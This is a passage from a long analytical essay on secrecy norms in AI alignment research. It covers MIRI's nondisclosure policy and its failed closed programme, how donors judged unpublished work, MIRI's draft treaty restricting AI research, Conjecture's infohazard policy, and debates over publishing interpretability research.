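Gillen pushed back on the impression Kwa gave. He said he had learned more in the last six months than in any other part of his life, and he found the secrecy requirements "basically reasonable". He agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. He said communication problems had made it roughly twice as slow, and he thought more research experience would have helped. He planned to publish the parts of his models that he considered valuable and safe.

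Gillen and Kwa can both be right about the rules. Gillen joined in May 2023, eight months after Kwa, and according to Barnett the team began to understand what Soares wanted only around June, so Gillen saw little of the period when the missing context hurt most. Gillen was also judging what the rules required, while Kwa's main complaint was that they made people less willing to talk.

Barnett and Hebbar did not discuss the secrecy rules, but some of what they said affects how much blame the rules deserve. Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. He was disappointed by the lack of results, but thought he had learned a specific picture of the alignment problem that you can't really get from MIRI's public writing. He also said the team often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. He guessed that Soares hadn't told them where to look because he wanted to test their judgement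 or thought that telling people what to do tends to go badly. Neither reason involves infohazards, so a more open policy wouldn't necessarily have saved those months.

Hebbar was still excited about a direction he'd started at the end of June, which he said he would never have found without Soares. He also pointed out that work on a problem that isn't yet formal can depend on an intuition that one person may have well enough to make progress but be unable to pass on to anyone else. Even if Soares had been willing to tell the team everything, some of it might not have got through.

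The disappointing results also had causes unrelated to the rules. The team was inexperienced, and Soares met with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Soares said he had told Hebbar at the outset that he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give the project much of his own attention, and that they had settled on a grudging compromise. With so little of his time, the team might have struggled even with complete access to his ideas.

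Soares also disagreed with Kwa about what the secrecy rule had been. Kwa believed that ideas from Soares could leave the bubble only with Soares's approval. Soares later wrote that, under his agreement with Hebbar, the team's privacy obligations were to Hebbar and Hebbar's best judgement. He said he had tried several times to tell the whole team this, but perhaps hadn't got it across. If he is right, Kwa could have asked Hebbar, his teammate, whether he could share something, instead of Soares, a mentor who was available one week in six.

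## How the undisclosed research was judged

Kwa and his teammates could at least judge their own work, but donors and researchers at other organisations had to judge work they couldn't read. A group that says its research is too dangerous to publish may have a dangerous result, a dull one or none at all, and outsiders can't tell which from its silence alone.

### Paying for work nobody can read

Every year from 2016, a writer who posts as Larks published a long comparison of charities working on AI safety, then decided where to give his own money. He weighed what each organisation had produced against what it had spent. In an early edition, apparently written before MIRI's nondisclosure policy, he described MIRI's research as a "long-shot bet" that its view of the situation was correct. He thought MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if that view was correct.

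Comparing research output with spending requires seeing the output. Larks thought researchers probably shouldn't publish safety work that might help capabilities, but he saw that this created a problem for donors. Funding anyone who says their work is important and has to be secret would let charlatans take advantage of them, while refusing would give honest researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas to get funding. He also wondered whether it was wise to publicise that somebody else was doing secret research.

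In 2019 Larks wrote that it was hard to donate to MIRI "in good faith" when it disclosed so little. He pointed out that a group might publish nothing because it had nothing worth publishing, because its members enjoyed thinking they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad and didn't want to get caught. He thought MIRI's researchers were intelligent enough that they probably believed in their work, but history has plenty of talented, reclusive teams that spent years on something pointless. MIRI had admitted to slower progress than expected that year, but Larks gave this little weight because he thought such reports mostly reflect how keen an organisation is to sell itself.

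A LessWrong commenter who had endorsed giving to MIRI for years replied that they trusted it because of its general philosophy, which had led its staff to identify AI as a threat to human survival. They had never relied on outside experts to check the research. The commenter also doubted that secrecy had removed much of a check, since most academics and companies had no interest in the work MIRI did publish. Among the few outsiders who engaged with it, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai were in effect saying that they didn't see why it would work.

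The commenter had two replies to the suggestion that there were no real secrets. First, MIRI had kept a real result quiet before, when it spent months deciding whether to release logical induction. Second, Soares had said he used the new private research to solve the original version of the tiling agents problem. The problem is how an AI that acts only on what it can prove could trust a successor that reasons the same way. No consistent proof system of the usual kind can prove its own reliability, so a simple AI of this sort could approve only successors that reason more weakly than it does.

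This is decent evidence that MIRI wasn't a fraud. It is weaker evidence about whether the research was any good, since Soares hadn't published the tiling result and the commenter was taking his word for it. The commenter wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years, partly because of how Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, had behaved. Two people in the thread remembered that the foundation's reviewers thought MIRI's work was pretty terrible before the logical induction paper, and that the foundation made a substantial donation afterward because the reviewers liked the paper. If the two remembered correctly, MIRI's largest funder came to trust it because of a paper it had published.

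MIRI (2020) gave figures for that year's support in its December update.

| Source | Amount in 2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.38 million | 69% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker | $903,000 | 14% |
| Everybody else | about $1.1 million | 17% |

MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about $1 million more than these sources had given by then. It had expected to spend about $6.8 million, and attributed the difference mainly to pandemic precautions, including moving staff out of the city. It held no formal fundraiser that winter, and told donors it would make its case when its plans were more solid.

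Because its funding was so concentrated, MIRI could carry on as long as two institutions trusted it, whatever forum readers thought. A large foundation can also ask for a private conversation, which a $200 donor can't. So the policy probably hurt MIRI's funding less than it would have hurt that of a charity that relied on small donations. But the arrangement meant that very few people were in a position to say that the work wasn't worth the money.

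In a later edition, Larks wrote that he had accumulated many conflicts of interest and that another ethical constraint kept him from disclosing all of them individually. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict involving any organisation he reviewed.

### "Largely failed"

The LessWrong commenter had worried that if MIRI stopped publishing even its annual self-assessments, its supporters might plan around it for five years before learning that its staff had long thought the research was doomed. MIRI kept publishing the assessments, and the bad news came a year later.

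In December 2019 MIRI said that the research it had started in 2017 was making steady progress, though the concrete results were disappointing. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because they thought AGI might arrive before such slow research could produce anything usable. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI told its newsletter readers that it was scaling the research back and looking for "new angles of attack".

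Soares said he didn't know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong. If the problem was too hard for anybody, publishing the research would have changed little. If the theory was wrong, a sceptical reader might have found the flaw in 2018 and saved MIRI two years. If MIRI had the right idea and carried it out badly, outsiders with more engineering experience might have helped. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened because the relevant details are still private.

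The failure of MIRI's undisclosed research is, on its own, very weak evidence that secrecy did harm, because ambitious research usually fails. Suppose an open project of this kind has a 10% chance of success, and secrecy is equally likely to halve that chance or to have no effect. A secret project then fails 95% of the time if secrecy does harm and 90% of the time if it doesn't, so one failure would raise the probability that secrecy does harm from 50% to about 51%. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other groups' alignment proposals, including public ones, so by their own standard the closed programme didn't do unusually badly.

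The outcome doesn't give defenders of the policy much support either. Nothing dangerous seems to have leaked from the programme, but an approach that doesn't work usually contains little that would be dangerous to leak. The exception would be a method that was useless for alignment but still useful for building AI, and nobody outside MIRI knows whether it found one. Whether MIRI was right to adopt the policy depends on how likely a dangerous result looked in 2018, not on whether one occurred.

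Outsiders could judge some of MIRI's other work from that year. Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents. The older model assumes an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them, while in Garrabrant's framework these depend on how you choose to divide up the situation. Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering. MIRI thought these were its most interesting public results of the year, but warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, which made them a poor basis for judging MIRI.

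### From research to persuasion

After 2020 MIRI spent about two years looking for a better plan. It continued some of the closed 2017 research on a smaller scale, and Soares took on the team that Kwa joined in 2022. MIRI's senior staff also began to explain their views in public much more. They published long dialogues with others working on AI risk, and Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. These writings argued that alignment is hard and that most plans would fail. They contained opinions and arguments that MIRI had presumably held for years, and little that would help anyone train a model.

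According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the newsletter had been on hiatus since July 2022, and MIRI's new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change".

Malo Bourgon, who had run MIRI's operations and became its chief executive in 2023, had announced this change in January 2024. He explained that MIRI no longer expected the alignment field to progress quickly enough, and now hoped for an international agreement to halt work on AI smarter than people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and the public and politicians had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI predicted. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom.

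Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote that candid, honest communication was a good default because it brings important considerations into public debate. In a 2024 announcement meant to attract attention, he reported an autumn 2023 poll in which MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of 9 years until AGI and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Taylor said that MIRI had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of this kind in 2017.

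One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still where MIRI had the most to offer in the medium to long term, and that governments and AI companies lacked technical arguments for taking the risk seriously more than they lacked philosophical ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would put people off technical research.

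MIRI still kept technical secrets while speaking openly about the danger. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* had one objective, to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. When a commenter asked why MIRI was treating communication as separate from research, a staff member answered that what it needed to communicate was "nowhere near the research frontier". Reporters mostly wanted to know things like why nobody could simply unplug a dangerous AI, and answering that doesn't take a researcher. The staff member agreed that MIRI had explained its research badly, partly because communicating is hard and partly because "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose".

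That answer is probably the clearest sign that the practice had survived into 2024. It also shows why MIRI could easily be completely open about the case for stopping AI development and still say nothing about its technical work. The case doesn't depend on any unpublished result.

In 2024 Roko, a forum user with the same name as the author of the basilisk post, pointed out that MIRI had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. Its website, though, listed a workshop from 2018 and papers mostly from 2015, 2020 and 2021. He asked what MIRI had been doing for the past twelve months. A member of its communications team replied that it had a new team working on technical governance, did some work in Washington, and still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". By this account, much of MIRI's silence came from changing direction, but someone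 looking at the website could not have distinguished that from secrecy or idleness.

According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy work.

### An employee's verdict

The question of how to judge MIRI came up again in a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, when a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of recent outputs and their costs. For any project too dangerous to describe, the reader would have accepted the number of hours worked, the type of project, whether it was still going, and any later effect MIRI could point to. Publishing these details might have helped years earlier, because donors could have seen how MIRI divided its effort between open and closed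 research, while a rival would have learned almost nothing.

A MIRI employee replied that people were exaggerating the role of infohazards. MIRI had adopted its "closed-by-default" stance years ago to avoid speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but it had a different reason for not publishing full lists of outputs and budgets. It wanted to be free to try many strange things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify each one exhaustively. It was asking for money only from donors who could accept that.

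An outsider who assumed that the missing information was dangerous would have given MIRI too much credit in some cases. The reasons Soares gave in 2018 for withholding research included both hazard and convenience, and a reader can't tell which one caused a particular gap in the record.

The reader then asked which projects had been home runs and which had been justifiable failures. The employee, who stressed that this was a personal opinion, thought agent foundations had been a "slam dunk" and that many of its ideas had become foundational in discussions of agency. The employee also considered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, a slam dunk. The big research push "didn't pan out" and produced essentially nothing, the employee said, but had been "absolutely the right bet". The employee dated this push to 2020 and 2021, a little later than the programme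 Soares gave up on in December 2020, so the remark may refer to that programme's last phase or to whatever followed it.

Both of the employee's successes were public and the failure was mostly private, but the comparison isn't a fair test of secrecy. Other people can build only on ideas they've seen, so a closed project could not have become foundational to a wider discussion, however good it was. The subjects also differed, since agent foundations could succeed by making concepts clearer, while the closed programme needed to produce a way of building AI that worked.

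The employee also said that MIRI seems well calibrated when it estimates a project's chance of working out. This is the sort of claim that would reassure a donor who can't see the research. MIRI could easily support it by writing down its probabilities in advance and later publishing them beside the outcomes, with the projects' names removed if necessary. Its progress forecasts for 2018 were similar.

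### Did MIRI ever withdraw the policy?

MIRI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn its 2018 rule. No public notice of a withdrawal has come to light, and the later evidence is all indirect. In December 2020, most of MIRI's research outside the failed programme was also nondisclosed by default. The 2024 comment about keeping work secret used both the past and the present tense. The employee answering questions under the 2025 fundraiser described a stance MIRI had adopted years earlier, but didn't say it had ended.

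By December 2026 there was much less for the nondisclosure rule to cover. The latest posts on MIRI's updates page were about policy and outreach, including a memo on why people may be unable to shut down a rogue AI agent, a collection of Chinese statements on AI governance, and AI StopWatch, a new channel for news and analysis. An organisation that mainly wants attention for its arguments has little use for such a rule. It probably still applies, at least on paper, to whatever technical alignment research MIRI has left.

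### From voluntary silence to law

MIRI remained concerned about spreading dangerous ideas after its own secret research ended, and it now wants governments to impose the restraint it once practised alone. In November 2025 four members of its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI systems from getting more capable until it was safe to continue. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shortened version published the following May, presents the draft as one example of such an agreement. Its authors concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

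The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Limits on computing power aren't enough by themselves, because better methods let people do the same training with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and somebody could train it without telling anyone. A single idea can produce a large part of that reduction at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

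Article VIII of the draft would also require governments to prevent research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose AI, makes training possible outside monitored sites, or produces better AI chips. Governments could not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including through teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. An international body would decide which restricted work to ban outright and which to allow under supervision, and could revise the boundaries later.

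The paper calls restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argues that better algorithms would otherwise keep raising capabilities. Its main precedent is American nuclear law. Since 1946, information about making atomic weapons has been secret in the United States from the moment it exists, unless the government decides that publishing it would be harmless. Lawyers call this "born secret". A private citizen can create such a secret by accident, by working something out. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

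Like the nuclear rule, MIRI's 2018 rule kept research secret unless someone decided to release it. The draft treaty is narrower because it restricts only particular kinds of research. It also addresses two problems that the voluntary norm never solved. Soares hadn't specified when a withheld result could be released, while the draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as an alignment field with a record of solving its problems over several years. The draft would also require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental dangerous discoveries, something Leake's readers had tried to invent without much success.

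Unlike voluntary silence, a law would also bind people who don't share MIRI's worries. The drafters suggest that countries start with publication and funding, arguing that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That seems right for academics and for companies with reputations to protect, but much less convincing for a government running a secret project, which wouldn't publish anyway.

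The next year Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, took up the problem of enforcement. Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing banned research, in rough order of priority within each group. One is pre-publication review, in which organisations likely to do restricted research would submit their results to inspectors before release, perhaps with software doing the first check. Scher ranked it eighth of the twelve measures for organisations that have declared themselves, well below automated checks of their code and auditors in their offices. He thought whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would help most in finding covert projects.

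He gave reasons to doubt that controlling ideas would work for long. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop, and he knew of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Valuable algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Keeping today's methods from spreading would delay a covert project at first but give no continuing assurance that it had stalled. But he guessed that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He called this estimate speculative, and it depends heavily on whether people believe governments will enforce the law.

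Scher also warned that governments could misuse such powers to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. This is a much larger danger than anything in MIRI's 2018 policy. A nonprofit that keeps too many secrets mostly wastes its own work and its donors' money, and its critics can still say so, but a government that can decide which research is too dangerous to publish has power over everyone's work, including its critics'. Scher and colleagues answered that uncontrolled development of superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close will find that answer much weaker than MIRI does.

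MIRI's closed programme might not have been legal under this treaty. Soares had been looking for a method of optimisation as widely applicable as gradient descent. Scher and colleagues count new approaches outside deep learning among the main dangers, since these would probably need far less computing power and so could escape monitoring. MIRI could have argued that it wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed, but it would have had to make that case to an international body and show inspectors its notes.

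## Written rules for deciding what to withhold

Scher and colleagues wanted governments to decide which AI research people may share. Alignment researchers had already spent years trying to write their own rules. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, who later objected to the secrecy between colleagues at MIRI, asked the field to agree on which results to publish and what to do with the rest.

She didn't think researchers should each have to work this out alone. Deciding well takes knowledge of both AI and how technical progress usually happens, and people who each make a reasonable choice can still do badly as a group. Some organisations might already have had rules, but as far as she knew they didn't share or coordinate them. She wanted criteria for publishing, people to ask for advice, and a procedure for dangerous results, including who could see them and which experiments were safe to run.

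She also thought the right amount of secrecy would change over time. As long as no group can reach safe AGI alone, researchers need each other's results, so most results should be public. The case for secrecy gets stronger once one group might be able to do it alone.

One reader suggested publishing a result if it offers more alignment per unit of capabilities than other people's research does, assuming that things go well if alignment reaches some required level before capabilities reach a dangerous one. Kosoy answered that this criterion can fail for a group whose work is usually much better than average. As an invented example, suppose the rest of the world has produced 100 units of alignment and 1,000 of capabilities, a ratio of 0.10, and the group has added 100 of each. The overall ratio is now 200 to 1,100, or about 0.182. The group's next result would add 12 units of alignment and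 100 of capabilities. Its ratio of 0.12 is higher than the rest of the world's, so the group would publish it under the criterion, but doing so would lower the overall ratio to about 0.177. In practice, nobody can measure either quantity.

A researcher who had worked on infra-Bayesianism doubted that anyone could write a good rulebook, since a new insight is almost by definition something the rulebook's writer didn't foresee. The one rule they considered essential was to talk to a few senior people before deciding. They also described options between secrecy and full publicity, such as publishing a paper without advertising it or publishing it under a pseudonym. In a field with so many papers, it may get five citations and otherwise go unnoticed. Another commenter replied that software for comparing writing styles could one day identify pseudonymous authors, which would draw attention to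 exactly those papers.

Kosoy still thought guidelines could help people focus. They could ask how much of a missing ingredient of advanced AI a result supplies, and how practical and surprising the result is. But a good list of the missing ingredients would itself help people build AGI, and keeping it secret would make it hard to debate.

In February 2020, Michael Aird had already suggested a quicker test for individuals, based on information's "potency" (roughly, how much it could do) and its "counterfactual rarity" (roughly, how few people would have it if you kept quiet). The test was only meant for deciding whether a hazard was worth thinking about properly. Aird thought that constantly worrying about hazards would be paralysing.

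### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture published a far more detailed set of rules on 29 July 2022, about four months after it was founded. It wanted outsiders to hold it to these rules. It also hoped other organisations would adopt similar ones, because two groups can talk more freely if each knows how the other handles secrets.

The policy covers only information that could speed up AGI, so staff can't use it to hide something merely because it would embarrass the company. But it forbids revealing interest even in a published speed-up, so an engineer who tells a friend which paper the team is trying out may be leaking a secret, although the paper is public.

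Each project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Chosen groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, but the company can't take the information back |

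The coordinator was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, who had access to every secret and private project. Each project had an access document listing who knew about it and which facts they could discuss more widely. Conjecture preferred to make whole projects or code repositories secret, because individual ideas are hard to track. This avoids some of the difficulty Kwa had at MIRI, where nobody could tell which thoughts had come from Soares, but it also keeps more secret than necessary.

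The policy made it much easier to keep a project secret than to release it. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any project that could conceivably help capabilities was supposed to start out secret. Releasing a project required everyone to agree twice, as well as outside approval, so one nervous person could keep harmless work hidden.

Conjecture's staff could say that they were working on a secret project, but nothing more. Jessica Taylor thought this change would have improved MIRI's 2017 rule. Conjecture also asked for "meta-honesty", meaning that employees who are asked directly should admit that they follow a policy of hiding some things and explain why. This is in tension with the advice attached to the policy, which tells staff that it is usually easier and safer to avoid implying that any infohazards exist. An employee can follow both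 by avoiding the subject unless asked directly.

Conjecture would dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the people who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, the next person in line would decide. Conjecture treated honest mistakes differently and wanted staff to report them quickly.

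Conjecture also acknowledged that secrecy can isolate people. Most of its staff were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, and mainly by talking about work. Because people who feel isolated are more likely to reveal secrets, the company considered never assigning anyone only to secret projects, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret, but it promised neither.

### The leak arithmetic

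Conjecture justified all this with a calculation. Suppose each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets. The chance that all 30 do is 0.99 to the 30th power, or 74%. That chance falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% if each is 90% reliable.

This calculation assumes that people's slips are independent. If everyone's mistakes had one common cause, such as a badly configured shared folder, either all 30 people would slip or none would, and the chance of no leak would stay at 95% for people who are 95% reliable. Real slips are probably somewhere in between, which makes Conjecture's figures too pessimistic. But people may also take less care over a secret that 29 others know, in which case 95% is too high. The calculation also doesn't specify a time period, and a 5% chance of a slip in a month is far worse than a 5% chance over a career.

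Now split the 30 people into six projects of five, each with its own secret. At 95% reliability, any one secret survives with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. If everybody knew all six secrets, and anyone who slipped gave away everything, each secret would survive with probability 21%. So a need-to-know rule helps a lot. It doesn't make leaks any rarer, though. There are still 30 people who each have something to keep quiet about, so the chance that nobody slips is still 21%. What changes is that each slip gives away one secret instead of six. (Leahy is the exception, because he knows them all.)

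### One project from start to release

In an invented example, Ruth, a researcher at Conjecture, is studying how a small language model stores facts, which is a public project. She notices that feeding the model its training text in a particular order cuts the training time by a third. She doesn't know whether this works on large models, but the company has told staff to treat an idea they are unsure about as hazardous until they have checked it. She asks Leahy to make it a secret project, and he agrees.

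They write down what the secret covers, where notes already exist and who knows. Ruth's notes go into a restricted folder, and the access document lists her, her teammate Karl and Leahy. All three agree that colleagues may know that Ruth works on how models store facts.

Karl wants an engineer called Ines to run a larger test, so he asks the project leader and then tells the other members. If anyone objects, Leahy decides, and he can refuse even if nobody does. Later, at a coffee morning for alignment researchers, a stranger describes almost the same trick to Ruth. She can listen, but she can't discuss her own version, even if she'll never meet this person again. Conjecture calls the slow process in such cases "a feature and not a bug".

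By September the trick works. The team has also found that models trained this way keep each fact in one place, which makes them easier to inspect. Ruth would like to publish that finding. First, Ruth, Karl, Ines and Leahy must all agree to make it private. Then the three researchers and a strong majority of the outside reviewers must agree to publish it.

The reviewers can't tell whether the safe half gives away the dangerous half unless they know both, so the team has to tell them the secret before they can vote. Conjecture didn't explain how to do this. If the reviewers say no, Ruth can propose the change again later, but she can't appeal to anyone above them.

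LessWrong readers mostly welcomed the document but worried about delays. One expected outside reviews to take months when they should take days. This reader suggested that reviewers promise an answer within a month and that the coordinator answer simple questions about sharing on the same day. That reader also thought a second person should know every secret, because otherwise Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it gets to relax the secrecy, since they all have to agree.

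Another complaint was that Conjecture had written down a process but few criteria for identifying hazards. Apart from giving five examples of presumed hazards, the policy leaves project leaders and the coordinator to recognise hazards themselves. Kosoy had asked for both a process and criteria.

### What became of the policy

In *a retrospective after 8 months of work*, published that November, Conjecture wrote that the policy bound all its employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. The company thought its efforts so far hadn't slowed capabilities at all. It also resolved to publish its ordinary research faster and with less polish, because many researchers had said that useful short experiments were sitting unpublished.

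The rules changed slightly afterwards. The copy on the company's site, *Information Hazard Policy*, is still headed July 2022 and still requires outside approval, but it no longer names the possible reviewers, who were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth in the original. It also omits the original's promise to write better guidelines on levels after some months of trial.

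Conjecture doesn't seem to have reported how many projects it made secret, how many it later released, or whether outsiders ever voted on one. It could have published those totals without endangering anything. Critics pointed out in 2023 that, as far as they knew, the policy had no legal force and the leadership could drop it. Leahy had already changed his mind once, having earlier helped found an organisation devoted to doing AI research in the open. New staff had to sign nondisclosure agreements, but those don't oblige the company to follow its own policy.

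### Public first, private later

Thomas Kwa suggested nearly the reverse of Conjecture's rule. After his year on Soares's team, he argued in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues that a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so a team could work in public until it started getting impressive results and then go private.

Kwa's rule is attractive because most projects never get impressive results. Conjecture's rule burdens all of them with secrecy, while Kwa's lets anyone read and criticize their work. Under his rule, Kwa's own team might have heard much earlier that its ideas were less original than it thought.

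A team that waits for impressive results before going silent will already have published posts that show others where to look. Its silence also lets them infer that there is something to find, as the American physicists' silence did in 1942. And the team has to judge its own results, which is hard to do soberly when calling them unimpressive means admitting that it wasted two years. Staged secrecy is more likely to work when the early work is far from anything useful, as Kwa's was, than when the first result is already a faster way to train models.

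### Should researchers publish work on what goes on inside models?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, is the hardest case for all these rules. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to take a network apart and describe the steps it carries out. This could let people check whether a model is deceiving them, but it could also show engineers how to build better models.

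The worry became concrete in December 2022 with the paper Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, in which doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. H3 replaced most of the attention with a design in which doubling the length slightly more than doubles the work. The paper cites as an influence Anthropic's research into induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it then.

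H3 helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They suggested matching the audience to the risk. A risky finding goes first to a few trusted people in a shared document. Safer ones can go on LessWrong, then into a public preprint, then to a conference. They considered fundamental insights about how networks work the riskiest, and saw very little risk in another example of something already known. Under their proposal, researchers decide for themselves and ask someone more senior if in doubt, while beginners working without a mentor shouldn't worry much.

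They also warned against relying on a good track record. A few discoveries probably account for most of the harm and most of the benefit, so five harmless papers are almost no evidence that the sixth will be harmless. The warning is sound, and it poses a difficulty for Kwa's proposal as well as theirs, since a team that has published safely for years will feel entitled to keep publishing.

Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions from other researchers, who disagreed a lot. Neel Nanda thought that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, and that fear of indirect effects would paralyse a young field. Stephen Casper thought that work too risky to publish was often too risky to do. Lucius Bushnaq wanted researchers to understand a network well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected this to bring massive gains in capabilities, so he wanted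 stronger secrecy norms in place before anybody achieved it.

Commenters on the post debated whether understanding models for alignment can be separated from understanding them for capabilities. One side argued that publishing interpretability work must help safety relative to everything else, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Another commenter replied that today's interpretability tools are harmless only because they aren't very good. In this view, any tool that gave real insight would help alignment and capabilities about equally, and researchers might not learn which kind of insight they had until years after publishing it.

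Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, took a position between these. He supported the research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to improving capabilities much, so he thought growing the field in public made sense for now. But he expected that if the research ever became good enough to matter for safety, it would lead to serious capability gains first, and researchers would have to stop sharing it publicly before then, a decision he left to them. He hoped for a network across organisations whose members would share everything with each other and promise not to use it to build stronger systems.

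The weak point is timing, because researchers have to recognise the dangerous stage before they publish the result that shows they've reached it, and Soares offered no test for that. A commenter added that interpretability needs software tools as well as insights, and that tools get better because thousands of strangers use them, complain and fix things. The commenter preferred a world where, in five years, capabilities are six months further ahead but everybody can look inside their models.

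There was real influence in the H3 case but little sign of lasting harm. One participant in a later discussion knew of no capability gain inspired by interpretability that had persisted as models got bigger, though they thought a single such gain could matter a great deal. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) gives DeepMind's Chinchilla result as an example of harm. That result came from measuring how a model's performance depends on its size and training data, which doesn't require looking inside the model, so it tells us little about interpretability.

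Their practical advice was better. They thought it was safer to study what an AI values than how it plans, and that it was safer to make networks understandable to people than to other AI systems, which might use the knowledge to improve themselves. Researchers who choose topics this way have less to withhold later.

In practice the field stayed open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists many unsolved problems for anyone to work on. Its co-authors included Casper, Nanda and Bushnaq, along with staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic said it weighed each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI development, with a formal review for difficult cases.

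### Sharing in private

Soares's network would have needed a place to share research, and *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (porby, 2022) had already proposed one. Suppose an independent researcher who doesn't know anybody in the field well finds a training trick that makes models behave better but also learn much faster. Publishing it is dangerous, and keeping it secret may waste something useful. porby wanted a shared archive where work would be easy to submit but hard to read. Readers would be bound by legal agreements, and only a handful of them could see the most sensitive material. Those readers would tell newcomers whether somebody had already done their project.

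porby then asked about a dozen people in the field whether they'd use it. They thought it might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had, and nobody was keen to do the coordinating. porby also concluded that staff at big companies wouldn't submit anything they weren't already free to publish. This is better evidence than most of the arguments about secrecy, because porby tested the demand and reported that there wasn't any.

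Another LessWrong user thought porby had given up too easily, since the field as a whole could suffer without an archive even if each researcher could get by. This user suggested that a safety lab or group of labs could instead let outsiders into its internal workspace if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. The user admitted that few might join, because academics need to publish and companies might see an employee who had read other people's secrets as a legal risk.

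One problem with informal sharing is that the person you tell may be less worried than you are. Ruthenis (2023), in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, proposed that alignment researchers not spread information that others consider an exfohazard, even if they themselves disagree, because otherwise worried people will stop talking to everyone else. The rule exempts anything you already knew or found out for yourself, so nobody can stop you from discussing it by declaring it an exfohazard.

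One critic asked why Bob should get to decide whether you pass on what Alice told you about her research, just because he thinks it dangerous. The objection seems right. If Alice asks you to keep her work to yourself, you should, but if every worried bystander had the same power, the most frightened person in the field would decide what everyone else could discuss.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | Is there an appeal? |
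|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Project members, the coordinator and outside reviewers | Whether the work could speed up AGI | Anyone can propose a new level, but the coordinator has the last word on who is told |
| Kwa | The team | How impressive its results are | None specified |
| Soares | The researchers | How close they are to improving capabilities | None specified |
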